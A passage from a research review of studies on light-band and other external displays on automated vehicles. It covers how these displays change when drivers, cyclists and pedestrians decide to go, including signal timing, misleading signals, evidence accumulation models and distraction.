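Drivers, like pedestrians, tend to go sooner when a yielding car has a display. In a simulator experiment published in 2025, they went about a second sooner. It is much less clear whether displays generally delay cyclists, as one did in the 2026 experiment.

### Two cars and one gap

Several driver experiments use a narrow passage, where parked vehicles on both sides of a street leave room for only one car. Two cars arrive from opposite ends at the same time. German law does not specify who goes first, so one driver has to give way, and both lose time if each waits for the other.

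Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have tested this situation repeatedly in driving simulators. Rettenmaier, Pietsch and colleagues (2019), in *Passing through the bottleneck*, studied 46 drivers. Rettenmaier, Albers and Bengler (2020), in *After you?!*, studied another 43 and found that those who met cars with a display got through faster and crashed less often.

In the 2020 experiment, one group of drivers met cars with a display and the other group never saw one. Participants in the pedestrian studies may have been slower without a display because they were waiting for its signal, but this can't explain any delay in the second group of drivers.

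*The Matter of How and When* (Rettenmaier and Bengler, 2021) examined which part of the encounter a display shortens. In the study, 31 drivers met an automated car that gave way by braking in two steps. In some runs, the car also moved a metre towards the edge of the road. In some, a screen on its front showed a green arrow between two lines to indicate who should go first. The arrow is closer to an instruction than a light band is.

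Drivers took less time to get through with either the display or the sideways movement, and the least time with both. The researchers filmed the drivers' feet to separate the time spent deciding from the time spent moving. Most of the time saved came before the foot began to move towards the accelerator. On their third encounter with both cues, drivers had a foot on the accelerator about 1.3 seconds after the signal began.

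Rettenmaier and Bengler think drivers need a display's help because braking is hard to see from straight ahead, where a slowing car's image changes very little. A display appears all at once, while the sideways movement took ten metres to complete. But in about half of the runs, drivers braked before the car gave any signal, so a display could not have saved some of the time they lost.

At the end of the experiment, the car signalled that it was yielding, then switched to an orange arrow and drove on. All 31 drivers said they noticed the change, but 15 (48%) crashed. In two earlier experiments with similar failures, 95% and 97% of drivers crashed. The researchers attribute the lower crash rate to the orange arrow, though different people took part in each experiment. In *After you?!*, drivers took longer to get through the passage after experiencing such a failure.

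### A light band on the oncoming car

In the doctoral thesis *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, Li (2025) tested a cyan light band on all sides of the car, much like the one in the 2026 experiment. Forty drivers each met an oncoming car at a narrow passage 32 times, and the car gave way in half the runs.

Drivers saw a label on the screen that marked each car as automated or as driven by the experimenter, who sat behind a curtain and pretended to work the pedals. Software moved both kinds of car in the same way. Only cars labelled as automated had the band, and only in half of the runs in which they gave way. It came on as the car began to brake, and drivers had read beforehand that it meant the car was yielding.

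Li timed when drivers began their last acceleration before the passage. They began after 5.27 seconds when the automated car had a band, 6.19 seconds when it had none, and 6.33 seconds when they thought a person was driving. Only the difference between 5.27 and 6.33 seconds was statistically significant. However, the two kinds of car without a band behaved identically and produced nearly the same times, so a fair estimate is that drivers started about a second sooner with the band. The average for automated cars without a band is less precise than the one for "human-driven" cars because it comes from about half as many runs.

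These figures are also some evidence that drivers were not waiting for a missing signal. They had reason to expect a band on an automated car but not on a human-driven one, so waiting for it should have made them take longer with the unlit automated car, but they took no longer.

The true time saving may be larger than a second because Li timed only runs in which the driver went through first without a collision. This excluded 19 of the 160 runs with an unlit automated car but only 2 of the 160 with a lit one. Most of the excluded drivers probably hesitated until the automated car stopped waiting and drove through, so their long delays are missing from the average.

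Moving the car aside helped drivers even more than the band did. They accelerated after 5.15 seconds when the car moved a metre towards the edge of the road, compared with 6.72 seconds when it only braked. In interviews, 35 of the 40 drivers said the car's sideways position was important to their decision. Most also found the band useful, and one said it was "almost like knowing someone is waving at you".

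Li's results give no clear evidence that a display saves drivers more time when the car's motion is ambiguous. The band improved drivers' understanding of the car only in the ambiguous case, when the car did not move aside, which fits that idea. But Li found no significant interaction effect on drivers' times.

Drivers seem to go sooner than pedestrians. Judging by the speeds and distances Li gives, the band came on about 3.7 seconds into the run, and the car stopped about six seconds later. If response times were measured from the start of the run, drivers accelerated about 1.5 seconds after the band came on, well before the car stopped. Wilbrink and Oehl's pedestrians, by contrast, watched a pulsing band for more than five seconds before they set off. A pedestrian who sets off too soon is already in the road, while a driver can still brake before the passage.

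### Drivers at junctions

Portouli, Nathanael and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of external HMI for automated vehicles (AVs) on drivers’ ability*, ran a field experiment with 40 participants. Two cars facing each other at a four-way junction both had to turn left at the same moment, as in the 2026 driver scene. Drivers decided faster when the automated car signalled that it was yielding, according to a summary in *eHMI on the Vehicle or on the Infrastructure?* (Lingam, De Winter and colleagues, 2024).

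The 2026 driver scene is based on the virtual-reality study by Colley, Fabian and Rukzio, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence about other kinds of junction. Li reports only ratings from Avsar and colleagues' (2021) simulator experiment at a T-junction, where a light band made drivers feel safer and accept automated vehicles more.

Lingam and colleagues tested what happens when the car does not yield. Their 43 participants drove along a simulated road and turned right at ten T-junctions, where an automated car approached from the left. The car came into view when the driver was 70 metres from the junction. In one drive it had no display, and in another a cube on its roof glowed green if it would slow down and purple if it would not. In a third drive, a roadside device like a traffic light showed the same colours. The researchers explained the colours and told drivers they could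 ignore them.

When the car did not yield, drivers entered the junction 6.85 seconds after it came into view with no display, 7.20 seconds with the cube and 7.76 seconds with the roadside light. Going later was the cautious response in this case. But with either display, drivers were already going slower when the car came into view, before they could see the cube, so some of the 0.35-second delay with the cube must come from a more careful approach rather than from reading the signal.

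Entering later did not always leave more room. With the cube, fewer drivers pulled out in front of the car (13% of runs, compared with 21% without a display), though this difference was not statistically significant. More pulled out close behind it instead. As a result, the two vehicles passed the same point less than two seconds apart about as often with the cube (60% of encounters) as without a display (57%). With the roadside light, this share fell to 43%.

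The researchers did not analyse times for cars that yielded, because the cars approached some junctions more slowly than others, which affected who went first. Drivers let the yielding car go first in 29 runs without a display, 6 with the cube and 5 with the roadside light, out of about 215 runs in each condition. Li's drivers showed the same pattern. In both experiments, the display's clearest benefit was that far fewer drivers missed the chance to go.

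| Study | Drivers | Situation | Result with a display |
|---|---|---|---|
| *After you?!* | 43, in two groups | narrow passage, simulator | shorter passing times, fewer crashes |
| Rettenmaier and Bengler | 31 | narrow passage, simulator | shorter passing times when the car yields |
| Li | 40 | narrow passage, simulator | 0.92 s sooner than with an unlit automated car (not significant), 1.06 s sooner than with a "human-driven" car |
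| Portouli and colleagues | 40 | two opposing left turns, field experiment | faster decisions |
| Lingam and colleagues | 43 | T-junction, simulator, car does not yield | 0.35 s later with a display on the car, 0.91 s later with one at the roadside |

The drivers' faster entry in 2026 therefore fits what other researchers have found. The amount of time saved is harder to compare because Li timed an acceleration on the approach, Rettenmaier and Bengler timed the whole passage, and Colley and colleagues timed entry into a junction.

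### Why a cyclist may have less to gain

At a narrow passage or a deadlocked junction, a display can let a driver go without slowing down or waiting to see what the other car will do. The cyclist in the 2026 scene had priority. If she would have kept riding anyway, a display can only delay her, by making her slow down to check it.

Suppose a cyclist rides at 5 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and speeds up again at 1 metre per second squared. If she slows to half her speed and recovers at once, she loses about 0.9 seconds. If she stops, she loses about 3.8 seconds, plus the time she stands still. She loses part of this time while speeding up again, and she may do that after entering the junction, in which case her entry time would not include the full delay.

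The cyclist also has a worse view of the display. A driver at a narrow passage looks straight at the oncoming car, but a car about to turn across a cycle path may be beside or behind the cyclist, who then has to look sideways or over her shoulder. At 5 metres per second, she travels 5 metres during a one-second glance without a clear view ahead. Turning her head or riding very slowly also makes it harder to keep her balance.

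Some drivers also found it a burden to look away from the road ahead, even though they don't have to balance as cyclists do. In Lingam and colleagues' study, some participants complained that they had to search for the car on their left before they could read the cube on its roof. Several preferred the roadside light because it was straight in front of them.

A cyclist may also need the display less, because she can tell more easily whether a car is braking when it is beside her than when it is coming towards her. If the car brakes while she keeps her speed, it drops back. She loses this advantage when the car is behind her or when both are slowing down.

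The same display could speed up cautious cyclists and slow down confident ones. Without a display, a cautious cyclist may brake for every car that might turn across her path, even when she has priority. An early signal that she can see without turning her head could let her keep riding.

### Does the cyclists' delay recur?

Research on displays for cyclists covers more than how soon they go. Al Taie's doctoral thesis (2025) describes ten studies of interfaces between automated vehicles and cyclists. Al Taie began with observations and eye tracking in real traffic, used the results to set requirements for new designs, and then tested the designs outdoors and in simulators.

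According to the thesis, an interface has to suit cyclists' needs, work in different traffic situations such as junctions and roundabouts, make sense in different countries, and cope with many cyclists and vehicles at once. Working in different traffic situations is the requirement most relevant to timing, since a signal that ends a deadlock might distract a cyclist who already has priority. An interface could meet all four requirements and still make cyclists enter a junction later.

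In an online survey, Li and four co-authors asked drivers, pedestrians and cyclists how a driver should communicate in a shared space. Both pedestrians and cyclists expected drivers to settle who goes first with hand gestures, nods and eye contact more than with headlights or the horn. The three groups differed more over how a driver should alert others to a risk. This is a small reason to doubt that one signal suits everyone, but the survey had few participants and measured preferences rather than behaviour.

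In a virtual-reality study that Lingam and colleagues describe, von Sawitzky and colleagues (2020) put the signal on the cycle path. The signal showed whether a gap in traffic was safe to cross, and participants rated its information higher than having no signal. With a signal on the path, cyclists might not need to look over their shoulders, but the ratings don't show that they go sooner.

These cyclist studies don't show whether the 2026 delay recurs, and the driver experiments can't show that for cyclists. A second timing result may exist elsewhere. Colley and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which cyclists rode stationary bicycles in virtual reality, and one in which a real bicycle met real vehicles. Such a result would count as a replication only if the cyclists met a yielding car both with and without a display.

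A new experiment could test whether cycling or having priority causes the delay by swapping the scenes. Cyclists would meet an oncoming car at a narrow passage, while drivers with priority would drive straight past an automated car waiting to turn across their lane. If priority is the cause, the display should speed up the cyclists and delay the drivers. If the cause is the difficulty of riding and looking at the same time, cyclists should benefit less from the display than drivers in both scenes, and least where the car is beside or behind them.

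## How does the moment the signal comes on change the moment people go?

If the light band in Colley and colleagues' experiment came on only once the car had stopped, people had already learned most of what they needed to know from the car's motion by the time they saw it. A signal that comes on while people are still unsure can get them moving much sooner. Psychologists have a mathematical explanation for this, and several experiments have tested the effect of lighting the same display earlier or later.

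### Gathering evidence until it is enough

Evidence accumulation models treat a decision as a running total. What a pedestrian sees at each moment adds to the total or takes away from it, random noise pushes it up or down a little, and she goes when it reaches a boundary. Cautious people have higher boundaries than bold ones. The basic equation is

dA = s dt + σ dW

where A is the total, s is the strength of the evidence, dt is a short step of time and σ dW is the noise. In laboratory tasks, s usually stays the same throughout a trial. In traffic, it changes as the car approaches.

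*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply such models to traffic. The earliest, by Gustav Markkula (2014), is about drivers' braking. Another, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, explains both whether and when drivers turn left in front of an oncoming car. Several comparisons suggest that gradual accumulation describes people's timing better than a fixed delay or a simple threshold does, but the models don't consistently perform better than other kinds. Most of the publications did not test their model on new data, none modelled cyclists, and 23 of the 28 share an author with the review.

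Only one of the 28 uses an eHMI as a source of evidence. Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, extended the basic equation to

dA/dt = −αA + s(t) + ε(t)

where −αA makes old evidence fade and ε(t) is the noise. They calculate s(t) from a "generalized time to arrival", G. With their fitted values, it is

G = τ + 0.75(D/v′ − τ) + 0.59(τ̇ + 1) + 0.94H

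Here, τ is the time until the car would arrive if it kept its current speed, D is its distance, and v′ is the speed pedestrians are assumed to expect, 50 km/h. The third term is zero when the car holds its speed, because τ then falls by one second every second, making its rate of change τ̇ equal to −1. Braking makes the term positive. H is 1 when the signal is on and 0 when it is off.

The strength of the evidence is then s = arctan(0.59(G − 1.64)). The evidence favours crossing when G is above 1.64 seconds and not crossing when G is below that. The arctangent keeps s below 1.57, however long the car would take to arrive.

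Pekkanen and colleagues fitted most of these values to button presses by 20 people in virtual reality. The 0.94 comes from a second experiment, in which 20 of the 40 participants encountered some cars that flashed their headlights as they began to brake. The flashes had the same effect on pedestrians as an extra 0.94 seconds before the car arrived. Another group saw a pulsing light band instead, but the researchers left that group out because the band's effect was considerably smaller.

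The model reproduces the general pattern well, including that people tend to cross either while the car is far away or when it has almost stopped. It predicts exact times less well. For cars that flashed their headlights, its predicted averages were off by about half a second, which is as large as the effect of some displays.

### One braking car, three signals

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian at 14 metres per second (50 km/h). It starts to brake 32 metres from her, slows by 3.5 metres per second every second, and stops after 4 seconds, 4 metres short of her. She starts watching it one second before it brakes, when another car has just passed. The fitted equation gives the evidence below.

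| Time since braking began | Speed | Distance | Evidence per second, signal off | Evidence per second, signal on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 s | 14 m/s | 46 m | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 0 s | 14 m/s | 32 m | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 1 s | 10.5 m/s | 19.8 m | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| 2 s | 7 m/s | 11 m | −0.11 | 0.42 |
| 3 s | 3.5 m/s | 5.8 m | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 4 s | 0 m/s | 4 m | 1.57 | 1.57 |

At 2 seconds, for example, the car is 11 metres away and travelling at 7 metres per second, so τ is 1.57 seconds. The distance term subtracts 0.58 and the braking term adds 0.46, which makes G 1.45. This is just below 1.64, so the evidence is slightly against crossing. The signal raises G to 2.39, so the evidence then favours crossing.

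Without a signal, the evidence almost disappears between 1 and 3 seconds, because the car is getting closer about as fast as it is slowing down. In the last half second, the time to arrival rises sharply, and so does the evidence. A signal therefore adds most in the middle of the braking and nothing at the end, when the evidence is already at its maximum.

If we leave out the noise and the fading, we can calculate when a pedestrian goes by adding up the evidence second by second until the total reaches a boundary. Suppose this boundary is 1.5 for a bold pedestrian and 2 for a cautious one, both invented values.

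| Signal comes on | Bold pedestrian goes at | Cautious pedestrian goes at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s before braking begins | 0.8 s | 1.7 s |
| 1 s after braking begins | 2.1 s | 3.2 s |
| At standstill (4 s) | 3.9 s | 4.2 s |
| Never | 3.9 s | 4.2 s |

A signal that comes on when the vehicle has stopped saves no time for either the bold or the cautious pedestrian. The bold one has already started to cross by then, and the cautious one is already gathering evidence as fast as she can.

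In practice, the earlier signals should save much less time than the two or three seconds in the table. The example assumes that people notice the signal at once and believe it, and it uses the value for headlights, which had a stronger effect than a light band. In the tests by Pekkanen and colleagues, the headlights never flashed before the car braked, so the first row goes beyond what they tested. Some people also go before any signal can influence them. In 118 of the 3,000 trials run by Lyu and colleagues, participants pressed the button when the car had only just appeared.

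A signal that comes on only once the car has stopped may still save a little time, because a stopped car can drive off again. Tian and colleagues found that without a display, people's willingness to cross kept rising for a while after the car had stopped, as if they were still making sure. With a display, it rose less after the stop because it was already high. Drivers at a deadlocked junction may gain even more from a late signal, because the car opposite is stationary anyway.

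### Experiments that moved the signal

De Winter and Dodou rely on a virtual-reality experiment in which 28 people held a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The experiment also varied when the signal came on. Cars approached at 50 km/h and began to brake 35 metres away. The display changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres, which was about 1.1 seconds before braking began, as it began, or about 1.3 seconds after.

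Participants held the button for 65% of the encounter without a display, 70% with the late signal, 76% with the intermediate one and 79% with the early one. In an 8.4-second encounter, they felt safe for about 1.2 seconds longer with the early signal than without a display, and about a third of a second longer with the late one. When the car was 20 metres away, between 11 and 20 of the 28 participants pressed the button with the early and intermediate signals, compared with at most 5 when the display was absent or had not yet changed.

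In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had people walk across a virtual road in a room-sized simulator instead of holding a button. A car came round a corner at 48 km/h and, if it was yielding, began to brake 33 or 43 metres away. A bright white light band began to pulse 1 second before the braking for half the participants and 1 second after it for the other half. Every participant's consent form stated that the light meant the car was yielding.

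Both groups entered the road sooner when the band was on than when it stayed off, and the group with the early signal entered sooner than the group with the late one (p = .003). So a signal that comes a second after braking begins, as in the worked example, still helps, but less than an earlier one.

These experiments switched the display on at set moments. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* describes a system that decides during the encounter whether a signal is needed. It estimates when the pedestrian and the car would each reach the point where their paths cross, and compares the situation with 275 encounters that drones filmed at real intersections. The sign lights up if both seem to be holding back or both seem to be going first.

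The researchers compared this system with a sign that always lit up at 25 metres, about 1.4 seconds before the car began to brake. Their 32 participants started to cross 6.90 seconds after first looking at the car when there was no sign, 5.44 seconds with the fixed sign and 4.79 seconds with the adaptive one. People clearly started sooner with either sign than with none, but the 0.65-second difference between the two signs is small compared with how much people varied. That difference would not be significant on the t-test for separate groups that the researchers used for such comparisons (t is about 1.2), but it might be on a paired test, since the same people tried both signs.

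The adaptive sign lit up at different moments for different people, so it may have helped by being better timed for each of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an earlier signal caused any difference.

### Waiting for the light

A late signal can delay people. Devi Subramanian, O'Neal and colleagues (2024), in *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle*, tested adults and children aged 8 to 12 in virtual reality. When the driverless car yielded, a light on its roof changed from red to green. One group saw the light change early, another saw it change late, and a third saw cars without the light. The car stopped gradually in some runs and abruptly in others.

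Adults crossed sooner with the early signal than without a light. Children crossed later with the late signal than without a light, regardless of how the car braked. Both children and adults in the late-signal groups waited until the car had stopped.

The late green light seems to have made children wait for permission to cross. Without a light, they set off before the car stopped, much as children did with the early signal. The researchers worry that these children were relying on gradual braking, and they consider the late signal safer.

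These results support the idea that cyclists in the 2026 experiment waited for the band to light up, but only indirectly, because the roof light was red until it turned green. People have learned to stop for red but not for an unlit band, although the instructions the cyclists had read may have given the unlit band a similar meaning.

Pekkanen and colleagues' equation can't produce this kind of delay, because a signal that is off adds zero. But someone who expects a signal may treat its absence as evidence that the car won't stop. In the worked example, suppose an unlit display takes 0.94 seconds off the generalized time to arrival, as much as a lit one adds. If the display stays dark until the car has stopped, the bold pedestrian goes at 5.3 seconds, 1.4 seconds later than in front of a car without a display. This matches the cyclists' delay only by coincidence, since the size of the penalty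 is invented and the equation describes pedestrians. The example only shows that a display can delay people when they expect it to light up earlier than it does.

### When the car doesn't stop

People who act on an early signal have to trust that the car will stop before they can see it braking. In the worked example, the bold pedestrian with the early signal steps out when the car is 22 metres away and still doing 40 km/h. If the signal was false and the car never braked, it would reach her about 1.5 seconds after she set off. By then, at an ordinary walking pace, she would have walked 2 metres, to roughly the middle of the lane.

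Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested this with their false signal. In the participants' first 36 runs, the light was never wrong. In the 37th, it came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed. Most people had walked up to the edge of the road and stopped just before the light came on. They then had 2.8 seconds before the car arrived, but walking across the 4.2-metre road takes 3 seconds.

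Of the 53 people in the analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed. Some had noticed in time to step back, but others had walked far enough for the car to hit them. In the 12 earlier runs in which the car did not yield, the light stayed off, and only four people were ever on the road when the car passed. These figures exclude seven participants who had often walked in front of cars that weren't yielding.

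Ten of the 28 people used to the early signal were on the road, compared with nine of the 25 used to the late signal, although the researchers had expected the early-signal group to be more easily fooled. With groups this small, the true difference could still be about 25 percentage points in either direction.

The equal shares are surprising because people in the late group had, apart from one practice run, only seen the light come on after a car had been braking for a second. A car at full speed with its light on should have struck them as odd, but about a third of them stepped out anyway. They seem to have watched the light and neglected the car's motion.

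The test also doesn't show whether an early false signal is more dangerous than a late one, because the false signal came on at the same distance for both groups. The groups differed in their experience. An early false signal gives people more time to notice that the car isn't braking, but also more time to walk into its path.

The researchers repeated the false signal 13 runs later. This time, none of the 28 people used to the early signal were on the road, compared with 5 of the 25 used to the late one (p = .019). After the first failure, the early group had begun to enter the road later. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that these participants had learned to use the extra second to check that the car was slowing. People used to the late signal did not have that extra second if they still wanted to benefit from the signal. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the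 result, and they say the effect needs replicating.

### Braking for somebody else

A signal can mislead even when it works correctly. In *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) tested a car that sometimes brakes for a queue at the traffic lights ahead. Thirty people wearing headsets stood beside a single-lane road and could cross between two approaching cars. The second car always began to brake as the first one passed. In 24 of the 30 runs in each block, it stopped for the pedestrian, and in the other six it drove past to join the queue.

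The car had no display in one block, showed a slowly pulsing cyan light band in another, and flashed its headlights three times in a third. Both signals came on when the car began to brake, whatever it was braking for, and the researchers did not explain them. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to let somebody go, although the country's official road rules do not allow it.

Most people crossed either immediately or when the car had almost stopped. Lee and colleagues looked at the crossings in between, which began when the car was 6 to 39 metres away.

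| Signal | Crossings in between, car stopping for the pedestrian | Crossings in between, car joining the queue | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or light band | 21% with either | 11% without a signal, 7% with the band | 3 in total |
| Flashing headlights | 34% | 17% | 11 |

People could partly tell the two kinds of braking apart, since they crossed about twice as often when the car was stopping for them. It had to brake harder in that case, at 2.4 rather than 1.5 metres per second squared. The headlights raised the share of people who started to cross by a similar factor, about one and a half, whether or not the car was stopping for them, as one would expect of a signal that is the same in both situations.

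Pedestrians who wrongly set off in front of a car joining the queue were in danger if they hesitated first. The speeds and distances in the paper imply that the car passed the pedestrian 3.8 seconds after it began to brake, still doing about 27 km/h. Crossing took 3 seconds, so someone who set off at once was safe, but someone who first spent a second watching the headlights did not have enough time. People who crossed in front of these cars set off an average of 0.11 seconds later with the headlights than without a signal.

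The collisions were rare, at 11 in 174 runs with headlights, and involved only five people. The analysis leaves out another participant, whom the car hit in 17 of the 18 runs where it was joining the queue, with or without a signal. Thirteen of the 14 collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks, which suggests that people learned. They also seem to have become slower to cross in front of cars that flashed their headlights and did stop. So a signal that misleads people one time in five may also come to save less time.

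In this experiment, the light band neither misled people nor sped them up. A light band did both in Kaleefathullah and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers had explained it and made it brighter. A display seems to mislead people for the same reason it speeds them up, which is that they understand it and act on it. If light bands become common enough for everyone to know what they mean, the band's failure to mislead people in this experiment will be little evidence that it is safe.

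### How early should the signal come on?

Colley and colleagues, whose participants complained about late signals, recommend signalling during the approach. One way to do this is to light the display 3 to 5 seconds before the car arrives. If the car stops short of the pedestrian, that could mean either the time it would take to reach her at its current speed or the time until it stops. These two times are quite different at the speeds and distances used in the experiments.

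| Signal | Time to arrival at current speed | Time until the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Button experiment, early | 3.6 s | 5.0 s |
| Button experiment, as braking begins | 2.5 s | 4.0 s |
| Button experiment, late | 2.1 s | 2.7 s |
| Kaleefathullah and colleagues, early | 3.5 or 4.2 s | 5.5 or 7.0 s |
| Kaleefathullah and colleagues, late | 2.0 or 2.7 s | 3.5 or 5.0 s |
| Intent-recognition study, fixed sign | 3.6 s | 5.0 s |

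If the recommended number of seconds is calculated from the car's current speed, only the signals that came on before braking meet the recommendation. People started moving soonest with these signals, but for about a second they couldn't check them against the car's motion. If the seconds are counted until the car stops, a signal that comes on when braking begins, or a second later, can also meet the recommendation.

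The second reading has more in its favour. In the button experiment, a signal at the start of braking gave three-quarters of the benefit of the early one. It also lets people see the light and the braking together, so anyone watching can notice if a car lights up without slowing. Kaleefathullah and colleagues' first false signal shows that many people won't be watching, and the early group did better in the second. The case for waiting until the car brakes therefore depends on giving people the chance to check, although there is no proof yet that they would do so.

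In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the signals came on exactly as braking began and collisions still happened, so delaying the signal until the car brakes would not have prevented them. The display would also have to stay off until the car was set to stop for that particular person, and stay off when the car was slowing for a queue. Kaleefathullah and colleagues propose teaching pedestrians that a signal may be meant for somebody else. That would help adults who remember it, but the children who waited for a green light on the roof are unlikely to consider whom the light is meant for.

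All of these experiments tested pedestrians standing at the kerb. For a cyclist, the effect depends on how far she is from the junction when the signal comes on. If she is riding at 5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, she needs 2.5 seconds and about 6 metres to stop. If she also needs a second to notice and understand the light, it has to come on when she is at least 11 metres from the junction, or she will already have begun to brake. Even a signal that comes on 5 seconds before the car stops could be too late if she is already closer than that.

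## How does distraction change the effect?

A display can only help people who see it, and people in traffic usually have other things to look at. But most tests of displays put one attentive person in front of one vehicle on a quiet street. Colley and colleagues added distraction to their experiment because real traffic is usually more complicated than that.

### Four kinds of distraction

Researchers use the word "distraction" for at least four things, including visual noise and interference. Visual noise, such as a group chatting on the pavement, may draw a pedestrian's eyes but can't get in her way. Interference, such as a cyclist riding across her path, will delay her even if she has noticed everything and has already decided what to do.

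A secondary task, such as typing on a phone, occupies a road user's eyes and part of their attention, so they can miss a signal even on an otherwise empty street.

The display itself can also be a distraction, because someone who keeps looking at a light on one car has less time to look at the car in the next lane.

### Being slower and being helped less

Distraction can delay people without changing a display's effect on them. In this invented example, using a phone delays pedestrians whether or not the display still helps them.

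| Pedestrian | Without display | With display | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 10 s | 9 s | 1 s |
| On the phone, display still helps | 12 s | 11 s | 1 s |
| On the phone, display no longer helps | 12 s | 12 s | 0 s |

Using a phone changes the display's effect only if the display saves more or less time for people on a phone than for people who are not, which is an interaction effect. As with the comparison between roles, a significant saving in one group but not the other is not enough to show an interaction.

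The answer can also depend on whether the time saved is measured in seconds or as a percentage. If a display saves attentive people 1 second out of 10 and distracted people 1.2 seconds out of 12, distracted people save more seconds, but both groups save 10%.

### A cyclist in the way

In the pedestrian scene of the three-role experiment, the visual noise was people standing about 8 metres away, and the interference was a cyclist who rode across the participant's path. On average, pedestrians entered the street after 18.08 seconds with interference, 13.40 with visual noise and 14.37 with neither. The effect of distraction was significant (F(2,78) = 12.20, p < .001) and came from the interference; visual noise alone made no significant difference.

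People may have spent the extra four seconds waiting for a clear path rather than deciding. Suppose a pedestrian realises after 14 seconds that a car is letting her cross, but a cyclist blocks her way until 18 seconds. She enters at 18 seconds, although she decided as quickly as she would have on a clear road. If a display lets her decide at 13 seconds, she still enters at 18, so her entry time does not reflect the display's benefit. Researchers could avoid this problem by timing people from when the way is clear, or by having them press a button once they have decided.

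It isn't certain that people crossed four seconds later. Pedestrians' total duration varied much less than their entry times, so a four-second delay should have been obvious there, but distraction had no significant effect on it. Some people may also have been recorded as entering when they had only stepped over the line at the kerb while waiting. A passing cyclist would discourage them from doing that.

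A drop in false entries could produce the whole effect. With the same invented times as before (1 second for a false entry and 20 for a real one), if the share of false entries fell from a third to a tenth, the average would rise from 13.7 to 18.1 seconds, although nobody would cross any later.

Distraction had no significant effect on when drivers or cyclists entered the junction. This may be due more to where the interfering road users were than to whether participants were driving or cycling. In the cyclist scene, the interfering pedestrians crossed the street beyond the junction, so they could not block cyclists from entering it. Drivers turning left probably met the crossing cyclists only when leaving the junction.

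Colley and colleagues report no interaction between display and distraction for entry time among pedestrians, drivers or cyclists. They list only significant effects, so there may have been an interaction too small to detect. A rough estimate from the drivers' results is that the study could reliably detect an interaction only if the display saved about 3 seconds more at one level of distraction than at another, which is more than twice the average time saved.

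### Who looks at the car sooner?

The headset also recorded when people first looked at an automated vehicle. Colley and colleagues fitted a model to these times, and adding up its coefficients gives the display's effect in each scene. For cyclists with visual noise, for example, the effect is −3.39 + 3.34 = −0.05 seconds.

| Scene | Cyclists' first look with the display | Drivers' first look with the display |
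|---|---|---|
| Interference | 3.39 s sooner | 0.90 s later |
| Visual noise | 0.05 s sooner | 0.42 s sooner |
| Neither | 0.24 s later | 2.26 s sooner |

With interference, cyclists first looked at an automated vehicle after 7.04 seconds without the display and 3.65 seconds with it (95% interval for the difference, 1.4 to 5.4 seconds). The display gave almost no advantage with visual noise, and none when there was neither interference nor visual noise. Pedestrians facing interference looked within the first second with or without the display.

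Drivers first looked earlier with the display, and the difference was largest when there was no distraction. This suggests that the display does not mainly help people notice a car when a scene is busy.

Blinking probably didn't cause the cyclists' earlier looks either. They entered the junction after about 20 seconds, so a first look after 3.65 seconds probably came before the car had stopped for them. If the LED strip lit up only at standstill, it was probably still dark when they first looked. The cyclists had just read that the vehicles would communicate through the strip, so they may have been looking for it.

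People who looked at the car sooner did not necessarily enter the junction sooner. Averaged over the three scenes, cyclists entered later with the display, and people who looked early felt no safer than those who looked late. Judging by the paper's figures, the model covers only about 613 of the 720 runs. In the others, people may never have looked at an automated vehicle, or the eye tracker may have missed the look. If the display affected whether people looked at all, leaving out these runs could distort the comparison.

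Eye tracking showed that when bystanders were present as visual noise, drivers looked at them more than at the human-driven cars. The drivers still entered the junction at about the same time as they did without bystanders.

### A letter task on a phone

Lanzer and colleagues tested much more thoroughly whether using a phone changes the effect of a display. Their 115 participants, mostly students, each crossed a virtual two-lane street eight times, once for each combination of three factors: whether they did a task on a phone, whether a group of three simulated pedestrians also crossed, and whether the cars had a display.

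For the phone task, participants held a controller that looked like a phone in the virtual street. It showed a new letter every three seconds, and they had to press one of two buttons to say whether it matched the previous one. They could not pause the task. The display was a light strip low on the front of each car. Yellow dots moved outwards along it while the car was driving, and it flashed turquoise when the car slowed and stopped. The researchers explained the signals to participants beforehand.

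For the first 28 seconds, cars passed in both directions with gaps of about three seconds, too short to cross safely. Then a car from the left stopped, and the next car from the right did not arrive for another 14 seconds. Timing started when the first car stopped and ended when the participant stepped onto the street.

The researchers excluded six people who repeatedly crossed through an earlier gap, and had nine others repeat the runs in which they had done so. They also deleted 13 runs with negative times, because the participants had mistakenly waited on the street. The same error may have spoiled the pedestrians' entry times in the three-role experiment, but here it was rare and the researchers caught it.

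In the remaining runs, people set off between 0.38 and 5.36 seconds after the car had stopped. Nobody used the flashing strip to set off while the car was still braking, so the display could only shorten the brief wait after it stopped.

Lanzer and colleagues report each effect as a coefficient and say they "effect coded" the factors. If that means they coded each factor as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the difference between the two conditions is twice the coefficient.

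| Factor | Coefficient | Effect on starting time |
|---|---|---|
| Phone task | 0.18 | 0.36 s later |
| Other pedestrians crossing | −0.09 | 0.18 s sooner |
| Display | −0.04 | 0.08 s sooner |

The average times support this reading. People were slowest with the phone alone, at 2.31 seconds, and fastest with the group and the display, at 1.74 seconds. The difference of 0.57 seconds is close to the sum of the three effects in the table, which is 0.62. With a coding of +½ and −½, the effects would add up to half as much.

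The phone therefore delayed people by more than four times as long as the display saved them. All three effects were statistically significant, but the 0.08 seconds saved by the display is too little to matter to someone waiting at a kerb.

None of the interactions was significant for starting time. The phone delayed people, but there is no evidence that it changed how much time the display saved them, though it may have. If the display saved attentive people 0.16 seconds and people on the phone nothing, the average saving would still be 0.08 seconds. Even with 115 participants, a study like this would fail to detect that interaction about three times in ten.

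#### Did the benefits disappear?

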